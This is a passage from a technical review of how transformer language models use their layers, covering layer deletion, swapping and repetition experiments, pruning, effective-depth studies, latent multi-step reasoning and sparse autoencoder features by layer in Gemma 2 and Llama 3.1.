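| B deleted | 11.0 | 1.1 |

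Deleting a layer removes everything it would have added, while swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both and changes only the input each receives. If swaps do little harm, neighbouring layers probably don't depend much on each other's output. Lad and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion but say that it needs further experiments.

Another experiment, in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, tested what a layer adds to the residual stream after it is moved. Before the midpoint, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an output closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own usual output. What these layers add seems to depend largely on what the stream still lacks when it reaches them. After the midpoint, a moved MLP kept producing its usual output, which was nearly perpendicular to its neighbours' outputs, so later MLPs appear to be more specialised. This is better evidence of a change in the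 middle of the network than the deletion results, which show only how much a layer matters.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also used CKA, a score for how similarly two layers represent the same set of inputs. The scores formed blocks of similar neighbouring layers instead of changing evenly with depth. The researchers combined these blocks with their other measurements and with earlier work on neurons to propose four stages:

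| Stage | Proposed work | Measured signs |
|---|---|---|
| De-tokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deleting or swapping; attention does much of the work and stays close to the current token |
| Feature engineering | Build up features from the context | Classifiers detect word meanings best; the logit lens is still unsure of the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear; the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
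| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and unlikely tokens | Suppression neurons appear; MLP outputs are largest |

**De-tokenization.** If a model assembles words early, its early layers should attend mainly to nearby tokens. For each layer, Lad and colleagues measured how much of an average token's attention goes to the few tokens before it, such as the previous five. In all three original model families, this share was high in early layers and declined progressively in later ones. They also compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that didn't. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 strongly connected the word's last token to its first, but showed no similar pattern in the other sequences.

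The catastrophic failure at the first layer is much weaker evidence for this stage. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, converting raw token vectors into the form that all later layers take as input. Without it, the later layers receive input unlike anything they had in training, so the model would fail whether or not the first layer assembles any words. Kaplan and colleagues also found whole words easiest to recover well after the first layer.

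In GPT-2 small, attention heads in the first layer match word pieces with the pieces before them, and some neurons in that layer respond to the topic of a whole passage. Lad and colleagues' further claim that the first layer depends only on the current token is therefore too strong.

**Feature engineering.** "Bank" means different things in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The researchers trained simple classifiers at each layer to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. It was always low, at roughly 53 to 63% where guessing gives 50%, but the same curve appeared in all five model families.

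This task tests whether a layer distinguishes the meanings of a word, which isn't a very abstract ability. The SoLU report found something similar in the early layers, in neurons for "die" in different languages. The classifiers suggest that models continue to work out word meanings well into the middle layers. The logit lens prediction was still spread over many tokens at these depths, so the model had information about meaning that it hadn't yet turned into a prediction.

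**Prediction ensembling.** Predictions read with the logit lens became steadily more confident from about the model's midpoint, where prediction neurons begin to appear. These neurons become less common in the last 10% of layers, but the prediction kept changing there, sometimes faster than before. Lad and colleagues therefore proposed a separate final stage.

**Residual sharpening.** In all 16 models, MLP outputs grew towards the end of the network and were largest in the last few layers. This may be partly because the residual stream vector tends to get longer as layers add to it, so a late MLP needs a larger output to turn it by the same angle.

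In a more direct test, the researchers ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row, as in 4-5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident than in the original model. Higher confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy, but some benchmark scores also improved when the repeated layers were 80 to 90% of the way through the model.

The NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and calls the stages a hypothesis instead of a framework. The new name is broader. Good calibration sometimes requires lower confidence, but the repetition test only showed confidence increasing.

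### What the stages add to the SoLU account

The first two stages match the early and middle layers of the SoLU report fairly closely, but the accounts of the late layers differ. The SoLU report describes re-tokenization there, while Lad and colleagues describe a stage that mostly promotes tokens and a final one that mostly suppresses them. Their results neither confirm nor rule out re-tokenization.

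The stages give rough positions for the changes, using ordinary models and measures that apply to every layer. The swaps also provide information about order that a collection of neurons can't. In InceptionV1, a car detector needs wheel and window detectors in the layer before it. If the middle layers of a language model depended on each other that strictly, swapping two neighbours should do serious damage. It doesn't, so most of what these layers do evidently doesn't need the layer immediately before. But the experiment only swapped neighbours, so it doesn't show that layer 8 could be swapped with layer 20.

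The stages are also averages over a million tokens. A model has to assemble a word like "stragglers" from pieces but not a word like "the", so the same layer may be assembling one word while it looks up facts about another. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that individual tokens may take different paths, that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can belong to several stages.

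In the second half of GPT-2 XL, neighbouring attention heads became more alike, while in Pythia 1.4B they became less alike. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia has 24. Lad and colleagues think the extra layers allow more redundancy, though differences in training could also explain the difference.

### Residual connections as an explanation

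Language models might tolerate layer deletions simply because of how transformers are built. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is already there, so deleting a layer removes one term from a long sum. In an image network such as AlexNet, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so deleting a layer removes the next layer's only input.

Belrose and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Veit and colleagues deleted layers from trained image networks. Networks with residual connections, known as ResNets, still worked well, but networks without these connections didn't. The first layer of the ResNets was exceptionally important. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers, only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other made the predictions almost imperceptibly worse. Tolerance to deletion is therefore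 not specific to language, and it can't show that a network de-tokenizes anything.

But residual connections can't be the whole explanation, because the first layer has them too. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, work out what else is necessary. If we delete layer $\ell$, the next layer receives $h_\ell$ without the deleted layer's contribution, $F_\ell(h_\ell)$. It can cope if that contribution is small compared with $h_\ell$, because its input is then almost what it would have been. To find removable blocks of $n$ layers, Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the stream before and after each block:

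$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+n}\|}\right)$$

A value of 0 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0.5 means the two vectors are perpendicular. Deeper layers changed the stream's direction less than shallow ones did, except for the last layer.

The stream must also keep roughly the same format from layer to layer. *Transformer Layers as Painters* compares the middle layers to painters on an assembly line who each add a few strokes to a canvas. The painters share a vocabulary for paintings, so one can take over a canvas from another further back in the line.

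If layers make small updates in a shared format, a model would tolerate changes to its middle layers better than changes to its first and last layers, whatever kind of work the layers do. The deletion results are therefore compatible with four stages but don't require them. The evidence for the stages comes mainly from the other measurements, particularly local attention in the early layers and the neuron counts near the end.

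### Removing many layers at once

Engineers have a practical reason to care about this, because a model with fewer layers is cheaper to run. Gromov and colleagues removed the block with the smallest angle, then repaired the model with a small amount of further training. They tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then suddenly dropped to the level of guessing:

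| Model | Share of layers removed at the drop |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Gromov and colleagues suggested that this may happen because training fails to make good use of the deeper layers, or because the shallow layers store most of the knowledge the questions require. The result also depends heavily on the test. The loss on ordinary text grew gradually instead of jumping, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell with any amount of pruning.

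Later work shows that this second result matters more for understanding layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained each pruned model on answers written by its intact version. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. Retraining it specifically on GSM8K math problems raised its GSM8K score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below its original 79.3%. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, and Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

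### Tasks that depend on particular layers

Like Lad and colleagues, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time, but they tested the models on mathematics, programming and summarization. Summarization was mostly unharmed, but removing certain single layers sharply reduced performance on mathematics and programming. Some of these layers would look unimportant in an average over ordinary text. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports sharp drops on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K after removing middle and deep layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

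One reason is that errors accumulate in a long answer. Suppose a damaged model picks the same token as the original 95% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that it reproduces 100 tokens in a row is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1%. Many of the differences would be harmless changes of wording, but a wrong digit in the third line of a calculation usually isn't.

Accumulated errors explain only part of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 short problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially. Removing layer 23 from Qwen 2.5 made the model write many more programs with unbalanced parentheses, although its text remained largely fluent. These layers evidently take part in specific calculations that the rest of the network can't easily replace.

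An average over a million tokens can hide a layer's importance to a small share of them. If only one token in a hundred needed a particular layer, and the model got every one of those tokens wrong without it, agreement with the original would still be 99%. So the high scores in Lad and colleagues' experiment show that most predictions don't depend on any one middle layer, but a few may still need it.

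The sharp drops also occurred at different depths depending on the model and task. Shrestha and colleagues could remove some early layers from Qwen and some deep ones from Llama with little effect. There is no sign of an arithmetic stage at a fixed relative depth, even if the broader sequence of stages is similar across models.

### Running the middle layers twice

Repeating layers, unlike deleting them, tests whether more of the same processing helps. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), the developer dnhkng duplicated a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. The longer model scored better on every benchmark of the leaderboard and took first place in 2024. Duplicating a single layer did nothing, and duplicating too many made the model worse.

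From this, dnhkng infers that training creates circuits several layers long that work only as a unit. That is hard to reconcile with a middle section whose layers can run in any order. But swapping two neighbours leaves most of a seven-layer block intact, and the effect of one extra layer may be too small to notice. The developer also chose the block through a search, which tends to exaggerate gains. But according to dnhkng's *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, that search used difficult mathematics questions and a test of emotional understanding, so the leaderboard gains didn't come simply from picking the best block for the leaderboard's benchmarks.

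*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found modest but consistent gains on several benchmarks from repeating inner layers of other unmodified models. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compared depths directly by dividing a 24-layer model into six blocks of four layers and, late in training, adapting one block at a time to run repeatedly. Repeating layers 8 to 11 or 12 to 15 usually worked best, and layers 8 to 11 often gave the strongest results on reasoning tasks.

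Lad and colleagues had found benefits from repeating layers much closer to the output, but they measured confidence and performance on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. Repeating layers near the output seems to strengthen a prediction the model has already formed, while repeating middle layers gives it more steps to form one.

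## Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3: whether later layers build on earlier ones

If language models composed features layer by layer, as InceptionV1 builds its car detector from wheel and window detectors, their late layers would build on results from their middle layers, and problems with more steps would need more layers. The swapping experiments in GPT-2 and Pythia gave some evidence against this, but they mostly measured damage to the final prediction. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer affects what later layers do.

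The experiments mainly use Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, and much of the analysis is repeated on other Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. Most of the results come from only ten random mathematics problems from GSM8K. Removing layers especially hurts performance on mathematics, so if later layers build on earlier ones, it should be easiest to see there.

### What each layer adds to the stream

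Csordás and colleagues first compared the size of each layer's contribution with the size of the stream it reads:

$$\frac{\|F_\ell(h_\ell)\|}{\|h_\ell\|}$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The residual stream vector gets longer with depth, which would explain a gradual decline but not a sharp drop.

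They also measured the cosine similarity between each contribution and the stream, which shows whether the two point the same way. Suppose the stream is (3, 0), meaning that one feature is present with strength 3 and another is absent:

| The layer adds | Cosine | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | It writes a new feature |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | It partly erases the existing feature |
| (1, 0) | 1 | It strengthens the existing feature |
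| (−1, 1) | −0.71 | It partly erases one feature and writes another |

The last row shows a weakness of this measure, because the negative value hides the new feature. Superposition also blurs the picture.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero at the start, then mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It abruptly turned positive around the middle, at about the depth where the contributions shrank. The later layers therefore seem mainly to strengthen what is already in the residual stream.

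### Skipping a layer and measuring the others

To find out which layers depend on which, the researchers ran a prompt normally, then again with one layer skipped. For each later layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$\frac{\|F_\ell(\bar{h}_\ell) - F_\ell(h_\ell)\|}{\|F_\ell(h_\ell)\|}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the normal stream and $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the stream after the skip. In the earlier toy example, where layer A adds 1 to a stream of 10 and layer B adds 10% of its input, skipping A reduces B's contribution from 1.1 to 1.0, a change of about 9%. If B always added 2, the change would be zero, no matter how much A contributed.

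Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers and recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts, so that they wouldn't miss a layer that deep calculations need only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. But skipping late layers affected the model's output about as much as skipping early ones. Late layers evidently matter, but they adjust the prediction largely independently of each other.

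If a layer computes a result that the model will reuse, skipping that layer should also affect later tokens. The researchers therefore skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect only after that position. In this test, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. This is partly unavoidable, because layer 70's output can reach later positions only through attention in layers 71 to 80. But skipping layers just past the middle also had little effect, even though more than 30 layers follow them.

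The logit lens prediction also began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction of the current next token. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and a weaker one in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. But in Qwen 3 32B, the layers before about layer 40 of 64 barely used each other's results from previous tokens, and one layer at around that point brought most of that information together.

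Another test removed a layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the effects accumulate. It revealed isolated pairs of layers, some far apart, in which the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one. This helps explain why swapping two neighbouring layers often does little harm even though some layers build on others.

### Computation that needs several layers

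Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolated the part of a layer's output that exists only because an earlier layer ran first. For neighbouring layers $i$ and $j$, it is

$$U_{ij}(h) = F_j(h + F_i(h)) - F_j(h)$$

In the example with layers A and B, this is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1. For larger groups of layers, they also subtracted everything that smaller groups could explain. They then divided the size of the remainder by the size of the last layer's contribution. This ratio isn't a percentage and can exceed 1. For groups of three layers in Pythia 6.9B, it averaged 0.11 before training and 0.54 afterwards, which shows that layers learn to work together during training.

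The models also rely on this joint computation. In Pythia 6.9B, deleting the three-layer part multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 809, while deleting a random vector of the same size doubled it. Deleting the joint part raised perplexity more than deleting the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size, although the margin was small in Amber 7B.

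These results show that layers do not work entirely independently, but the second half could still mostly refine predictions. In Pythia 6.9B, layers 3 to 6 were the four neighbouring layers with the most joint computation, and perplexity rose from 19 to 8,146 when Kim and Lim removed them. Removing layers 22 to 25, which had the least, raised it only to 40. Amber was again an exception, with the most joint computation near the end. Kim and Lim examined only neighbouring layers, so their method would miss the distant pairs in Llama.

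### Harder problems, same layers

If a model solves a problem by combining the results of smaller steps, each step must happen in a later layer than the steps it relies on. More steps should therefore make later layers more important. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the average effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on the processing of later tokens. In a three-layer model with effects of 3, 1 and 0, the score is 1.25. With effects of 1, 1 and 2, it is 2.25.

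They calculated the score for competition problems of varying difficulty from the MATH dataset, and for questions from MQuAKE that require chaining two to four facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of facts, but with only 20 examples per level, the test could easily miss a modest shift. In one arithmetic example, they replaced the stream at individual tokens with an uninformative average. All the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, whether they belonged to an early or a late step of the calculation.

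*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) looked for the same effect in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The cosine usually turned positive between 56 and 75% of the way through the network. Models did not use a consistently larger share of their layers when they were larger, when they were trained to write out long chains of reasoning, or when the tasks were harder, ranging from everyday common sense to a high school mathematics contest.

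Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measurements are unreliable. They also used the logit lens to find the layer at which a model's prediction gets close to its final one. For one small model, this was layer 1 on GSM8K but layer 24 on the contest problems.

### A shallow model stretched over more layers

Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. The extra layers might perform new kinds of computation, or they might divide the same computation into smaller steps.

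To find out, the researchers trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They measured the error of each map as

$$\frac{\|h_\ell^{\text{14B}} - M_{\ell m}\, h_m^{\text{1.5B}}\|}{\|h_\ell^{\text{14B}}\|}$$

where $M_{\ell m}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $\ell$ of the large one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the large model looks like a stretched version of the small one. This supports the usual practice of comparing models by relative depth, but it is only one pair of models from one family. The error also depends mostly on the largest components of the vectors, so a small but important new computation could go unnoticed.

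*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first and last layers of Pythia models rotated the residual stream by large angles whatever the model's depth, while each layer in between rotated it less in deeper models. The extra layers therefore seem to go mostly to the middle.

The researchers also fitted the losses of about 200 language models and found that the part due to limited depth shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of layers. Averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose each of $L$ layers supplies $1/L$ of the same correction, with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the total error is then

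$$L \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{L^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

and in their analysis the loss is proportional to this variance. They conclude that most layers don't each add a level of abstraction, although groups of layers may still have different jobs. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, as they acknowledge.

### When the next token becomes readable

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), the conclusion is seemingly the opposite: models use more layers for harder predictions. The researchers studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the tuned lens, which adjusts the stream before applying the logit lens:

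$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Training chooses them to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell)\big)$$

averaged over many texts, where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own final prediction. The model itself doesn't change, but the lens learns to guess the final prediction from whatever the layer offers.

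In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer and about a third of the final predictions. The model eventually replaced about 80% of those early guesses. Gupta and colleagues describe the model as first guessing from word frequencies, then refining the guess as more context becomes available.

The lens might cause some of these guesses. When a layer contains little information about the next token, frequent tokens are the safest prediction, so a probe trained to match the final output will tend to choose them. With the ordinary logit lens, rarer tokens dominated the early guesses. Gupta and colleagues checked for bias by training a lens in which "the" counted a thousandth as much as usual. "The" was still among the most common early guesses, which makes a simple training bias less likely. The results clearly show that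 early layers lack most of the information that determines the next token, but it is less clear that the model actively promotes "the".

An activation patching experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use a lens. The researchers gave the model a sentiment task, with the answers "positive" and "negative", and saved the vector at the position where the answer would appear. They then copied it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU. The model still chose A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but after a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". By that depth, the vector evidently determined which answers were possible, and the remaining layers didn't use the question to correct it. The experiment doesn't show when the model chose among those answers.

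The tuned lens had predicted the depth of this change well in three of the four models. It failed for Llama 3 8B, where the guesses for the sentiment task included "neutral", which wasn't one of the options.

Gupta and colleagues then recorded the layer at which the model's eventual output token first became its top guess. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 for determiners such as "the", but closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia recalled a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first, second and third tokens became top guesses at about layers 27, 20 and 12 respectively. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. These figures are only for correct answers, and the pattern was less clear for wrong ones.

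Determiners are predicted correctly early partly because the early guesses are mostly frequent tokens. If "the" is nearly always the top guess at first, it will be right whenever the final token is "the", even if the model hasn't worked anything out. The order of the answer tokens is better evidence that difficulty matters, because names like "City" are not common guesses.

### Two different meanings of difficulty

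The two studies measured different things:

| | Csordás and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harder | A higher MATH level or more facts to combine | A less predictable token |
| What they measured | How much skipping each layer affects later tokens | When the final token becomes the top guess |
| Result | No change with difficulty | Harder tokens appear later |

Both results can be true. "Paris" might become readable after 20 layers and "the" after only 5, even if the model uses the same layers for two-step and four-step questions. After a token becomes readable, the remaining layers may still change its probability.

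A decisive test would keep the answer to a single token and vary only the number of steps needed to find it. It would use questions the model answers correctly without having memorised the final answer. Researchers could then change an intermediate result at different depths to see where later layers use it, and whether they use it deeper in the network when a problem takes more steps.

### Several steps before the first word

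Models can do several steps of reasoning without writing anything down. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to find the age, 86, and then the element, radon. If it answers immediately and hasn't memorised the combination, it must find the element in a later layer than the age, because information only moves forward through the layers. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

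Smaller models are much less reliable at this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability barely emerges in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, and that adding 500 tokens of background text removes most of it. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the combinations. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Models can therefore combine facts across layers, but a random sample of questions may include few cases of this.

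The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes studies in which early layers find the intermediate answer and later layers use it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this order only for short questions. They copied vectors from Llama 3 8B into another prompt and checked what the model wrote from them. For two-step questions, the intermediate answer was first readable at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6.

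They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. Early-layer readings are noisy, but the four-step result held after they filtered out the doubtful ones. If models often work this way, that would help explain why the depth score didn't rise on MQuAKE. Another possible reason is that models fail at the longer questions. Llama 3 8B got the answer and all the required facts right for only about a third of the four-step questions.

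*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a decisive test. It uses short stories about families. In one, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single token. The stories require two to ten steps, with 100 stories for each number of steps.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did poorly on the task. The researchers also changed one relationship in a story and used activation patching to find where the model passed that information on. In longer stories, the information generally started to reach later tokens in earlier layers than in shorter stories.

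Models may therefore fit in extra steps by starting sooner as well as by finishing later. The depth score would not show this because it is an average position, which falls when a model uses more early layers. Curth and colleagues also point out that the earlier studies averaged over many answer tokens, most of which may not have needed extra steps.

This evidence is still limited. The patching experiments used at most 30 stories per condition, included stories that the model got wrong, and changed relationships in the text instead of intermediate results. Nobody has yet shown in these models that a particular later layer uses the answer to an earlier step, and that this happens in a later layer when there are more steps.

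The effect was clearer when Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. Answers to longer chains then appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When the researchers adjusted only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer chains, but answers appeared at about the same depth for all lengths. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps. Transformers can therefore use more depth for harder problems, but training on ordinary text may lead them to use those layers for other things.

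## Sparse autoencoder features by layer in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to compare layers by their neurons. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should be easier to compare, and researchers no longer have to train their own SAEs. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 and has since added Gemma 3. Llama Scope does the same for Llama 3.1 8B. The most widely used versions have 16,384 features per layer for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. Other researchers have published SAEs for some of the same models, and the website Neuronpedia hosts many of these features with the passages that activate them most strongly.

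Liu and Deng ran the same tests on every feature of these SAEs, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Three tests on a feature's tokens

Liu and Deng use a feature's encoder vector to calculate how much each token in the vocabulary tends to activate the feature, and its decoder vector to calculate how much the feature promotes each token. They call the feature "semantic" if the top-scoring tokens from either calculation pass three tests.

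One test compares spelling. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where $d(a,b)$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other and $|a|$ is the length of $a$. The feature's score is the average over all pairs of its top ten tokens. Another test takes the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens, which is high if the model represents them alike. The last test checks whether a few tokens dominate. A softmax turns the top 100 scores into shares $p_t$ that add up to 1, and the test measures their entropy:

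$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

This is 0 if one token has the entire share and $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ if all 100 tokens have equal shares.

The ten output tokens that feature 0 in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes most are "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled", "coldest", "cold", "refrigerated", "frozen", "freezing" and "Freezer".

| Test | Feature 0 | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling similarity | 0.315 | at least 0.195 |
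| Embedding similarity | 0.424 | at least 0.332 |
| Entropy | 0.084 | at most 0.550 |

The spelling score averages very different pairs. "Freezer" and "freezing" are three edits apart, which gives 1 − 3/8 = 0.63, while "ice" and "coldest" are six edits apart, which gives 1 − 6/7 = 0.14. The entropy is so low that "freezer" must account for at least 98% of the total. The feature passes all three tests, and its tokens do share a meaning.

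Another feature in the same layer passes with "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC", which share little besides the letters "ex". So passing the tests means a feature is closely tied to a small group of similar tokens, whether or not they express an idea.

### A U-shape in Gemma 2 and a split in Llama 3.1

In both Gemma 2 models, the share of features that pass the output-side test is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and higher again towards the end. It averages 24% across layers in the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model. The share that pass the input-side test follows nearly the same U-shaped curve.

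In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that pass on the input side is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The share that pass on the output side starts near zero and rises to more than 50% in the last layer. The two curves cross at about layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1% of features pass on either side.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to tied embeddings. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, while Llama 3.1 8B uses two different ones. If an early feature in Gemma fires on "cold" and adds the embedding of "cold" to the residual stream, it also raises the output score of "cold". The feature therefore passes the output test even if its only role is to record that the word is there. The same feature would fail in Llama, where "cold" has a different output direction. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors also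 point in similar directions in Gemma 2 9B, with an average cosine of about 0.8, and much less so in Llama. This makes it even harder to tell whether a feature in Gemma records a word or promotes it as output.

If this explanation is right, both models have input features in early layers and output features in late layers, and the left arm of Gemma's U consists mostly of input features. But Llama is the only model in the comparison with untied embeddings, and it also differs from Gemma in its vocabulary, training and SAEs. Comparing two models that differ only in whether their embeddings are tied would be a much better test.

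### How firm the curves are

Liu and Deng set the cutoffs by hand. After inspecting features at several layers, they chose the median of each measure at one layer per model, then used the same three numbers everywhere. Raising the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the average share of passing features in Gemma 2 9B from 50.5% to 10.0%. The output-side curves kept nearly the same shape, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. The input-side curves changed more, with a correlation as low as 0.72 for Gemma 2 2B. The rise and fall with depth are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage, including Llama's 50%.

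The entropy test is also much weaker on the input side. For Gemma 2 9B, the cutoff there is 4.6050 and the maximum is 4.6052, so a feature can pass even when its scores are spread almost evenly over 100 tokens. Whether a feature qualifies therefore depends mostly on the other two tests.

As a check on the three tests, a language model judged whether each feature's top five tokens had one coherent meaning. Its judgments agreed well with the tests (kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the check included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, so it did not cover borderline cases.

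The researchers also deleted features while Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were processing text. They chose up to 100 semantic features in each of eight layers and paired each with a non-semantic feature that had a decoder vector of about the same length and fired at the same position. In 88 to 100% of pairs, deleting the semantic feature changed the score of that feature's top token more than deleting the other feature did. This is a lenient comparison, because the other feature had no particular connection to that token. But deleting the semantic features also changed the prediction as a whole much more.

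The effect was largest in the late layers. In Gemma 2 9B, the median change in the top token's logit was about 1 in layers 5 to 25, then rose to 2.1 at layer 30, 3.5 at layer 35 and 7.1 at layer 40. In Llama, it rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30.

### Input and output features in steering

If the features on the left side of Gemma's U-shaped curve are input features, boosting one of them shouldn't make the model produce its tokens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens its decoder promotes most and calculated two scores.

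The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly increased the feature's activation. The score is roughly the probability the model then gives to the highest-ranked token on the list.

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in the layers between scored low on both. This pattern supports the explanation of the U-shape without relying on a comparison between the tied models and Llama.

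One input feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has a list made up of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of only 0.000005. When researchers boosted it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature changed the model's representation of the current word, and later layers predicted what usually comes next. By contrast, when researchers boosted a layer 22 feature for "hair", with an output score of 0.81, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

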